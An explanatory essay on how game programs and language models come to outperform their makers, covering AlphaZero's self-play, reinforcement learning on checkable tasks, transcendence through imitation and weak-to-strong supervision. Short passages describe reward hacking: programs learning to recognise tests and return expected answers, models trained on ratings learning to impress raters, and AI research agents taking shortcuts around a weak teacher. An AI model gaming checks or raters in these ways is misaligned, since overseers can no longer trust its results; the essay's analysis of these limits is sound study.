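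His last argument is not persuasive either. Many people think that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's, and anyone who disagrees can still accept that a program without a will plays better checkers than Samuel did. Wiener needed only the claim about ability, and the two men hardly disagreed on that. However, Samuel did not come to share Wiener's worries. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he later commented on Wiener's work and referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

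### The bootstrap fallacy

Even if a program can learn to play better than its author, it may not be able to go on improving indefinitely. The early learning programs kept stalling at a low level, and Hall reports that this is why many researchers call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy".

One explanation is that each discovery makes the next one harder. A program such as Lenat's AM searches for new concepts by combining the ones it has. Each new concept adds more combinations to search, and eventually the program finds almost nothing useful. Hall reports that genetic programming, in which programs evolve by variation and selection, had the same problem.

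Another explanation is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for certain answers over others. A weak bias leaves too much to search, while a strong one speeds up learning but restricts what the program can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse. Samuel's program had a strong bias because it could consider only weighted sums of features from his list. It learned quickly, and he soon judged that his tests had reached "the stage of diminishing returns".

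Hall answers that evolution faces the same growing search and would have stopped at single-celled organisms if there were no way around the problem. He is most persuaded by the argument that science has no apparent upper limit, even though every scientist does, and that people who could build one machine as intelligent as a human could build a scientific community of them. The point about evolution seems stronger, because the claim that science has no apparent limit is a generalisation from experience, like the bootstrap fallacy itself.

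Even if the fallacy is real, there is no reason for a program to stall at exactly its author's ability. AM never became a better mathematician than Lenat, but if Samuel's claim is true, his program surpassed him before it stalled.

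## How search and self-play carry a program past its programmers

Samuel's checkers program looked ahead and learned from games against itself, but it could learn only how much weight to give features that Samuel had listed. Later programs took both methods much further. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely by looking ahead faster than any person can. AlphaZero learned by self-play without a list of features.

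### Why look-ahead improves a crude judgement

Suppose a chess program judges positions only by counting pieces. A pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and a positive score means White is ahead. The two sides are level, and White can either take a defended pawn with the queen or move the knight to give check and attack a rook at the same time. Black can answer the check only by moving the king.

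| White's move | Score at once | After Black's best reply | After White's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| Knight attacks king and rook | 0 | 0 | +5 |

A program that scores only the position right after its own move takes the pawn and loses its queen. If it also examines Black's replies, it uses minimax, which scores each move by the reply that is worst for White. Taking the pawn then scores −8, so the program moves the knight instead. If it searches one move further, it finds that the knight will win the rook. Chess players call this a fork, and the program found it without being told what a fork is.

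Look-ahead helps because consequences not yet reflected in a piece count eventually lead to captures, which change the count. Deeper search helps a great deal in chess, but not in every game. Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau constructed artificial games in which searching deeper leads to worse moves.

A program can also skip much of the tree through alpha-beta pruning. Once it knows that the knight move is worth +5 and that Black can answer the pawn capture by winning the queen, it doesn't need to examine Black's other answers to the capture. With 30 legal moves in every position, a program that always happened to try the best moves first would need to score only 1,799 of the 810,000 positions after two moves by each side. Real programs have to guess which moves are best. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and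 colleagues, 2017) describes how the strongest chess programs of the time made these guesses, partly by using a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one. These programs also kept searching until any exchange of pieces was finished, because counting the pieces partway through an exchange is misleading.

Deep Blue relied heavily on speed. It examined 200 million positions a second, while Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put the human figure at 2. However, Deep Blue's design slides for the Hot Chips conference describe chip speed as "secondary" and set a goal of including every evaluation term from the chess books. Its evaluation of positions therefore came largely from people, and Ashby would not have counted its victory as outplaying its designers. But it could find moves that its programmers had not written into it and could not have found themselves.

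This approach did not work for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, the game is so subtle that no scientist managed to write successful rules of thumb for it. A program would have to learn how to judge positions instead.

### One step of AlphaZero's search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced in 2017, learned that judgement without any human games. AlphaZero is a more general version that also plays chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. Both use a single neural network:

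(p, v) = f(s).

For a position s, the network outputs p, which gives each move a probability of being the one to play, and v, which estimates the result from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program uses the network to guide a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and records three numbers for each move a from a position s:

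- P(s, a), the probability that the network gave the move
- N(s, a), how often the search has tried it
- Q(s, a), the average value of the positions that followed

At each position in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves from s, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have turned out well so far, but it adds a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has hardly tried. The bonus shrinks as the tries accumulate.

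For example, in a position with three legal moves, after 16 tries and with c equal to 1, the bonus for move A is 0.6 × √16 / 11, or about 0.22.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The search tries C, the move to which the network gave the lowest probability. It follows C to a new position, where the network estimates the result at 0.65 for the player choosing the move. C now has two tries and an average of (0.25 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.45, so the search will try it again. If later positions are just as promising, C will get most of the remaining tries.

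AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 of these tries, or simulations, before each move during training. Suppose 240 go to A, 160 to B and 1,200 to C. The search's recommendation, written π, is then 0.15 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.75 for C, which corrects the network, since it had rated A highest.

The search averages its evaluations of positions, whereas Deep Blue used minimax. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because the odd errors in their estimates tend to cancel out. Minimax selects extreme values, so it can carry the largest error up to the root of the tree.

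### The loop

Self-play turns the search's corrections into training examples:

1. The program starts with random weights.
2. It plays a game against itself, running a search before every move and storing each position with its recommendation π.
3. At the end, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that, for each stored position, p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
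5. The improved network guides the next games, and the cycle repeats.

In step 4, the procedure tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + k‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when p equals π. In the example it is about 1.92 (with natural logarithms), and it would fall to 0.73 if the network gave the three moves the same proportions as the search. In the last term, θ stands for all the weights and k is a small constant. This term discourages large weights so that the network does not memorise its examples.

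The network learns to predict, without searching, the moves that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better predictions and so finds even better moves. Samuel used a similar idea when he corrected a position's score with a score from further ahead.

Self-play training can begin with random weights, even though the network's guidance is useless at first, because some simulations near the end of a game reach finished positions, where the rules determine the correct score. From these the network learns to judge positions close to the end. This makes the search reliable a few moves earlier, and the process repeats back towards the opening.

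AlphaGo Zero also used selection in Ashby's sense. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept updating a single network, and it still reached superhuman strength.

### What came out and what went in

AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 specialised chips to the older program's 48. In a second run, a larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games. This version reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played whichever move the network gave the highest probability.

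The rating without search is more relevant to Ashby's question, because a player that does not look ahead has only its judgement. That rating, 3,055, is not far below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. By the Elo formula, the network should take about 37% of the points against that version. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human play, but the ratings come mostly from games between programs. Even so, the network probably judged Go positions better without looking ahead than its programmers could after careful thought.

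The programmers supplied the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. They arranged the network's input as a 19 × 19 grid to match the board and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. They also supplied the learning method, a network design from image recognition, and a great deal of computing power. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games.

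AlphaGo Zero's programmers did not supply any human games, openings or strategy. They even left out a rule that all earlier Go programs had, against filling in one's own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of influence and territory. Later it found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and came to prefer some variations that nobody had known.

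For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It correctly predicted 54% of professionals' moves, against 49% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. Yet the self-taught player was playing better within 24 hours of training, so AlphaGo Zero's strength did not come from playing more like people.

A defender of the design limit could say that all this is still brute calculation, only done in advance. If a game lasts 200 moves on average, the three-day run involved about 1.6 trillion simulations, and a person who did one every second without sleeping would need 50,000 years. That is a fair reason to call AlphaGo Zero an inefficient learner by Chollet's standard. But the claim was that makers cannot build a better player, not that they cannot do so by giving it more practice than they could ever have. The practice also left behind something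 more useful than a record of calculations. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, the program it defeated. (It ran on much more powerful hardware, so it was not necessarily doing less arithmetic.)

### Knowledge that people lacked

A program might win only by applying familiar ideas more accurately, so winning does not prove that it has learned anything new. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested for new knowledge by trying to find ideas in AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to grandmasters.

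When the network processes a position, its units produce a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of such lists, so that the product v · z is larger when the concept is present. To find these directions, they took continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred and others that it rejected, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

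v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program learn to play such positions, and if it contained something present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones.

In one example, White has massed its pieces against Black's king, and most chess players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back to its own first rank and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, though it seems to waste the attack.

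Four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in similar ones. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that all four improved. The 2025 version says more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement. The sample is very small, and the players improved only in the sense that they chose AlphaZero's move more often, not that they won more games. Still, if some of the best players in the world had something to learn from the network, its programmers can hardly have put that knowledge there. In this case, the grandmasters' success also fits David Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever a machine understands.

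In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. They found that professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves became associated with better play.

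*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes a natural experiment that helps separate the effect of the new programs from other possible changes, such as in training methods. Korean professionals doing military service had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their colleagues with access did. The review also reports that move quality had been fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017, and then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most.

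This research is partly circular, because a program scores the moves and a player who copies a program will score well. Players do copy programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched such a program's much more often since 2017. But the program must also have had something worth copying. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to AlphaGo Master in 2017. In a remark reprinted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

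### From games to mathematics and code

Games are still a rare case of people adopting strategies that machines discovered, according to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. That might mean self-play suits games and little else. MIRI argued in its reply to Chollet that there is no sharp line between Go and the problems people solve in general, since human civilisation also taught itself, without learning from aliens. That is true, but civilisation had thousands of years and the real world to test its ideas in, and a program needs a faster way to find out whether it has succeeded.

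In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers automatically by comparing them with known solutions or running code on test cases. Proofs are even better suited to this, because languages such as Lean let a computer verify every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, with steps of a proof in place of moves on a board.

Language models usually train in a simpler way. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of steps in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. People don't have to write example solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model called R1-Zero, trained this way, had gone from solving about 16% of a set of competition problems to solving over 70%.

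Training a program to write proofs differs from self-play in Go in two ways. Every game of Go has a winner, so even a random network gets useful results from its first game. A random network would almost never write a correct proof, and if every attempt fails there is nothing to reinforce, so the training starts with a model that has already learned from human text. Self-play also provides an opponent that improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games challenging, whereas mathematics needs a fresh supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

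### New abilities or old ones made reliable?

Since the model starts out with so much human knowledge, the training might merely bring out what it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for this in April 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after such training by a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

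1 − (1 − q)^k.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering it over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it has a 92% chance of solving each one. After training, it solves one problem 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate across the two problems has risen from 1% to 30% with one attempt, but fallen from 92% to 50% with 256.

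Several replies followed in the same year. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only solutions whose reasoning was also correct, as judged by another model, the trained model stayed ahead of the original. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. They found some tasks, including logic puzzles, that the trained model could solve and the original could not, however many attempts it had.

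Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented operations on strings of letters, so that none could have appeared in the model's original training text, and first taught the model each one separately. They then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined two operations. This taught it to handle combinations it had not practised, including longer ones, whereas training it only to imitate correct solutions did not.

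The replies seem to refute the claim that such training can never add abilities, although Yue and colleagues may well be right about the particular models they tested. The dispute is also partly about what "already in the model" means. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave every legal move some small probability. With enough attempts it would have played a perfect game by chance, so self-play taught it nothing if ability is measured by pass@k with unlimited attempts. A sensible standard has to limit the attempts to a number that someone could actually make.

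The dispute affects how far the method can go. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, it will not help with a problem that the model would solve once in a trillion attempts, and problems that no human can solve may often be that hard for the model. If a model can learn to combine skills and then combine the results, each round of training can bring harder problems within reach, as it did in Go. But even the more pessimistic answer would not show that people cannot build machines smarter than themselves, since a model that reliably produces its rarest good ideas could still solve problems that its makers cannot.

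### Where the score runs out

A checker may not test exactly what its designers intended. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to include, and a program may even learn to recognise the tests and return the expected answers. A Lean proof can be valid but prove a slightly different statement from the one the mathematician had in mind. In each case, more training can make the machine better at satisfying the checker without making it better at the task.

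The method has no obvious way to start on tasks without a reliable score, such as choosing a good foreign policy or deciding which scientific question is worth ten years of work. Developers can ask people to rate a model's answers, or train a second model to predict those ratings. But these scores reflect what the raters approve of, and a machine trained hard on them may learn to impress the raters instead of being right. As with Ashby's method, the machine could still surpass its makers at work they can recognise as good but can't produce. On other tasks, the ratings can't guide it beyond the raters' own judgement.

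AlphaGo Zero was also given the exact rules of Go, so it could try any move in its search and take it back, which a government cannot do with a policy. Training on mathematics and code might make a model better at such decisions too, because careful reasoning is useful in both. But these decisions have no reliable score, so the improvement would be hard to measure.

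## How a learner can outdo the people it learned from

Language models start by imitating human text, and imitation seems a poor way to surpass anyone. A student who copied a pianist perfectly would play only as well as the pianist. By the same reasoning, any model that learns to predict what people would write or play should at best equal them. In this section, the "makers" are the people who supplied the examples, considered individually unless otherwise stated, and not the programmers, who need not know anything about the subject.

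### Why a perfect copy is only average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of the objection and then found a way round it. They consider k experts, such as chess players who choose moves in various positions. Every move earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward that a player f earns on a set of test positions. Transcendence is the case in which the model, f̂, scores higher than every one of the experts it imitates:

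R(f̂) > max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k)).

In their setting, the model has unlimited examples, and each expert is equally likely to have supplied any of them, whatever the position. The proof that plain imitation fails is short:

1. The model learns how often each move occurs in each position. Since the experts contribute equally, this frequency is the average of their individual probabilities of playing the move.
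2. A player's expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the model's reward is the average of the experts' rewards: R(f̂) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k.
3. An average is never higher than the highest number in it.

If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that copies all three finds it 60% of the time. The objection therefore overstates how well plain imitation works. Imitation usually does worse than the best expert because it mixes that expert's moves with everyone else's mistakes.

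### Turning imitation into a vote

A group can beat its best member by voting. Suppose 101 people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 of them are right, and the number typically varies by about 5 from one question to the next. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is rare. The chance of a correct majority is

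Σ C(101, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(101−j), summed over j from 51 to 101,

or about 98%. Here C(101, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of 101. With only three voters, the chance is 65%. If each of the 101 were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, because voting strengthens whatever tendency the voters have.

A model that imitates these voters gives the right answer a probability of about 60% and so produces it about 60% of the time. To get the benefit of the vote, it would have to give its most likely answer every time. Users can bring this about with a setting called temperature, τ, which changes each probability p to

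p^(1/τ) / Σ p^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier answers, and near zero the most likely answer gets almost all of it. (In their proofs, Zhang and colleagues use exp(p/τ) instead of p^(1/τ), which has the same limit.)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two players who usually blunder, but in different ways. With invented numbers, the example might look like this:

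| | Blunder A | Good move | Blunder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Second player | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Model at temperature 0.5 | 26.5% | 47% | 26.5% |
| Model at temperature 0.1 | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Both players prefer a blunder, but they agree only on the good move, so the model at a low temperature nearly always plays it.

A learner can outdo its teacher even when it has only one. Suppose a player makes the best move 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 30 legal moves at random. The best move then has a probability of 71% and every other move 1%, so a model trained to imitate this player makes the best move almost every time at a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature far enough produces transcendence exactly when the model's most likely answers score higher on average than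 the best expert's. If most of the experts prefer the same mistake, a lower temperature makes the model worse.

### Chess students who surpassed their teachers

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks called ChessFormers on games from the chess website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others with limits of 1300 and 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers did not give them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three strengths, and it lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

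At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 would score about 95% against a player rated 1000. The ratings are only indirectly tied to human play, because the researchers rated Stockfish by playing it against bots that imitate human players. But an error of 100 points would still leave both networks above their teachers. The networks also chose their moves without search, so their advantage was in judgement, as Ashby required.

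Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers took 100 games by the network with the limit of 1000 and used Stockfish to compare its moves with those it would have made at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is what we would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder. When different players blunder in different positions, or in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

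The network with a rating limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those players' moves were not diverse enough. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. To check, they used entropy, adjusted for the number of legal moves, to measure how much players' choices varied in about 3,000 common positions. They found that variety fell as the rating limit rose.

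This explanation is plausible, but three networks are weak evidence for it. The common positions come mostly from openings and endgames, because hardly any two games share a position in between. Low entropy is also ambiguous, since players may choose the same move because it is good or because they share a misconception. An artificial experiment gives clearer support. Five simulated experts classified data with different random errors, and the model beat the best of them when the errors were large and varied and the temperature was low.

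### Experts who know different things

A vote needs many people who can each give a reasonable answer to the same question. Much of what people write is more specialised than that. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which a model can outdo its sources:

- Denoising removes errors that differ from one expert to another, as in the chess experiment.
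- Selection uses the answer of whichever expert knows the subject.
- Generalisation combines facts from several experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

The researchers tested all three with a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by about 54,500 facts. The names were invented, so a language model could not have seen the facts before. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete the facts.

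In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model that learned from all of them completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it was only about as accurate as a single expert. Temperature zero in effect selects the experts' most common answer. That answer was usually right because about 20 experts agreed on the truth about any given fact, while the errors of the other 80 scattered over many different answers. On yes-or-no questions, the wrong experts would all give the same answer, so the majority would nearly always be wrong.

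Selection can work without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test split equally between the two subjects, each scores 60%. If both wrote equal amounts about each subject, a plain imitator would also score 60%, as Zhang and colleagues' proof requires. But if each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. The proof does not apply here because it assumes that each expert is equally likely to have supplied each example.

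Abreu and colleagues proved that a plain imitator can beat two experts, a and b, only if

E[(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0.

Here rₐ is a's expected reward on a question, gₐ is the share of the training examples on that question that came from a, r_b and g_b are the corresponding values for b, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, whoever knows more about a question must tend to have written more about it. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts who mostly kept to subjects they knew, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy.

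Generalisation was harder. One expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay, and another might know which award that writer had won, so neither could say which award the film's screenwriter had won. The researchers trained a model on the experts' separate facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each fell within one expert's field, then tested it on two-step questions that crossed fields. It got 34% right, compared with about 20% for simple guessing rules. Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised its score to 37%. When the model could name the intermediate answer first (here, the screenwriter), it got over 60%.

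Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might learn to combine facts. Memorising 80,000 two-step answers takes more storage than memorising 54,500 single facts and one rule for joining them, so a learner biased towards simple solutions should find the rule. The model had learned the single facts almost perfectly but still failed on most of the two-step questions unless it wrote out the intermediate step, so in practice training evidently does not always find the simpler solution.

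They leave out a fourth possibility, that a learner could discover skills no expert has. Self-play can discover such skills without human examples, but their experiments do not test whether imitation can.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In these experiments the learner benefited from having many teachers, or from ignoring one teacher's random errors. A learner may also surpass its teacher because it already knows more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, because people may one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. They simulated that situation by having small language models teach large ones.

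They first trained a small model on a task with correct answers. Then they trained a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy that learned from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

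The students beat their teachers in almost every case. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. In chess, it helped to have the small model teach a medium-sized one, which then taught a larger one. On the language questions, the researchers added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. This raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the largest student.

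The students' extra ability came from the enormous amount of human text they had already learned from, and the small models' answers mainly showed them which of their abilities to use. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results too optimistic about machines whose abilities exceed anything in human text. They also suspect that such machines may copy human errors more easily than the students copied a small model's errors. The students did copy some of those errors, and with unlimited examples, plain training would have led them to imitate the small models perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

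Later research has mostly been about which errors a student copies. Li and Cai (2026), summarizing earlier theory in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, write that a student inherits whichever of the teacher's errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. For example, a student that can draw only straight lines cannot reproduce a teacher's wiggles, but it will copy a line with the wrong slope. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) found that a student can beat its teacher even when both are the same kind of simple statistical model, but only if the number of the teacher's answers it learns from lies within a certain range. With too few, the student has little to learn from, and with too many, it also picks up the teacher's random errors.

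The improvement can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that in one idealised kind of network the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth can cut the student's to a hundredth. They also found conditions under which the student does not improve on its teacher at all. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports a similar failure with real models, in an experiment where GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students of weak teachers still do worse than models that learn from correct answers.

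In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a recent Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude then reached 0.97 in five days. But both the teacher and the student were small models, and the agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found shortcuts that bypassed the weak teacher. On mathematics problems, one shortcut was to pick the most frequent answer, which was often correct.

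### Errors that everyone shares

A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters make. Suppose the 101 voters all share a false belief about 30% of the questions, and on the rest each is right about 86% of the time, with independent errors. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 70% of the time instead of 98%. Adding more voters would not help.

Li and Cai proved that disagreements among a model's teachers reveal how their errors differ but not what their errors have in common, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Finding the common part requires correct answers from another source, or some other knowledge of how the teachers came to be wrong. Selection can overcome a popular misconception only if people who know better wrote enough of what the model reads on the subject.

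The same limit applies in chess. In the position where AlphaZero retreated its queen, a model that imitated human players would probably capture with the rook, as most of those players would, and lowering the temperature would make that choice even more likely. Zhang and colleagues warn that their experiment provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. The networks beat each of their teachers by making fewer mistakes rather than by finding ideas that no teacher had.

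This refutes the claim that a learner can never surpass the individuals who taught it, but not the claim that it can never surpass its teachers' combined knowledge. If the maker is a whole civilisation, the design-limit argument requires only the second claim.

However, people sometimes make discoveries by combining what others already know. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described blood abnormalities in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. A model that could reliably make such connections across everything people have written might discover a great deal, even if every fact it used came from a human author.

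## When machines passed the best human players, game by game

A program that outplays its programmers may still lose to a champion, so a match against the best human players is a harder test. People often confuse four kinds of success:

- Solved: someone has worked out the result of perfect play from the starting position, and a program can always get at least that result.
- Better than all humans: the best programs reliably beat the best people under the ordinary rules. This is the usual meaning of "superhuman".
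- Beat champions under special conditions: the machine won, but with restricted rules, a very short match or an advantage in equipment.
- Expert level only: the machine beats most strong players but has not been shown to beat the best.

The table lists a landmark contest for each game. The last column describes the best programs as of October 2026, which may be much stronger than the program that played in that contest.

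| Game | Year | System | Human opponent | Result | Main method | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1979 | BKG 9.8 | Luigi Villa, world champion | Won 7–1 | Hand-written scoring of positions | Better than all humans |
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook | Marion Tinsley, world champion | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew | Search and stored endgames | Solved |
| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Won 3½–2½ | Search | Better than all humans |
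| Othello | 1997 | Logistello | Takeshi Murakami, world champion | Won 6–0 | Search with learned weights | Better than all humans |
| *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Watson | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter | $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600 | Text search and statistical scoring of answers | Beat champions under special conditions |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | Won 4–1 | Imitation, self-play and search | Better than all humans, with a known weakness |
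| Poker (two players, no limit) | 2017 | Libratus | Four professionals | Ahead by $1.77 million in chips after 120,000 hands | Self-play and search | Better than all humans |
| Dota 2 | 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG, world champions | Won 2–0 | Self-play | Beat champions under special conditions |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | AlphaStar | Players on the public ladder | Above 99.8% of them | Imitation and self-play | Expert level only |
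| Drone racing | 2022 | Swift | Three champion pilots | Won 15 of 25 races | Training in simulation | Beat champions under special conditions |
| Stratego | 2025 | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | Self-play and search | Better than all humans |
| Table tennis | 2025 | Ace | Five elite players and two professionals | Won 3 of 5 matches, then 0 of 2 | Learning by trial and error | Expert level only |
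| Generals.io | 2026 | An agent from Prague | The two strongest players | Won 189–67 and 32–18 | Self-play | Better than all humans |

### How much a single match proves

Deep Blue's win is the most famous of these results but among the weaker evidence. If two equally strong players draw half their games and each wins a quarter, each has about a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ out of 6. Kasparov had also won their first match, in 1996, by 4–2. Later programs removed the doubt. Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, and since then grandmasters have mostly played engines only with a handicap in their favour.

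AlphaGo's 4–1 win was a little more convincing, since a player evenly matched with its opponent would win at least four of five games 19% of the time. But a later version won all 60 of its online games against professionals around New Year 2017, and then beat Ke Jie 3–0.

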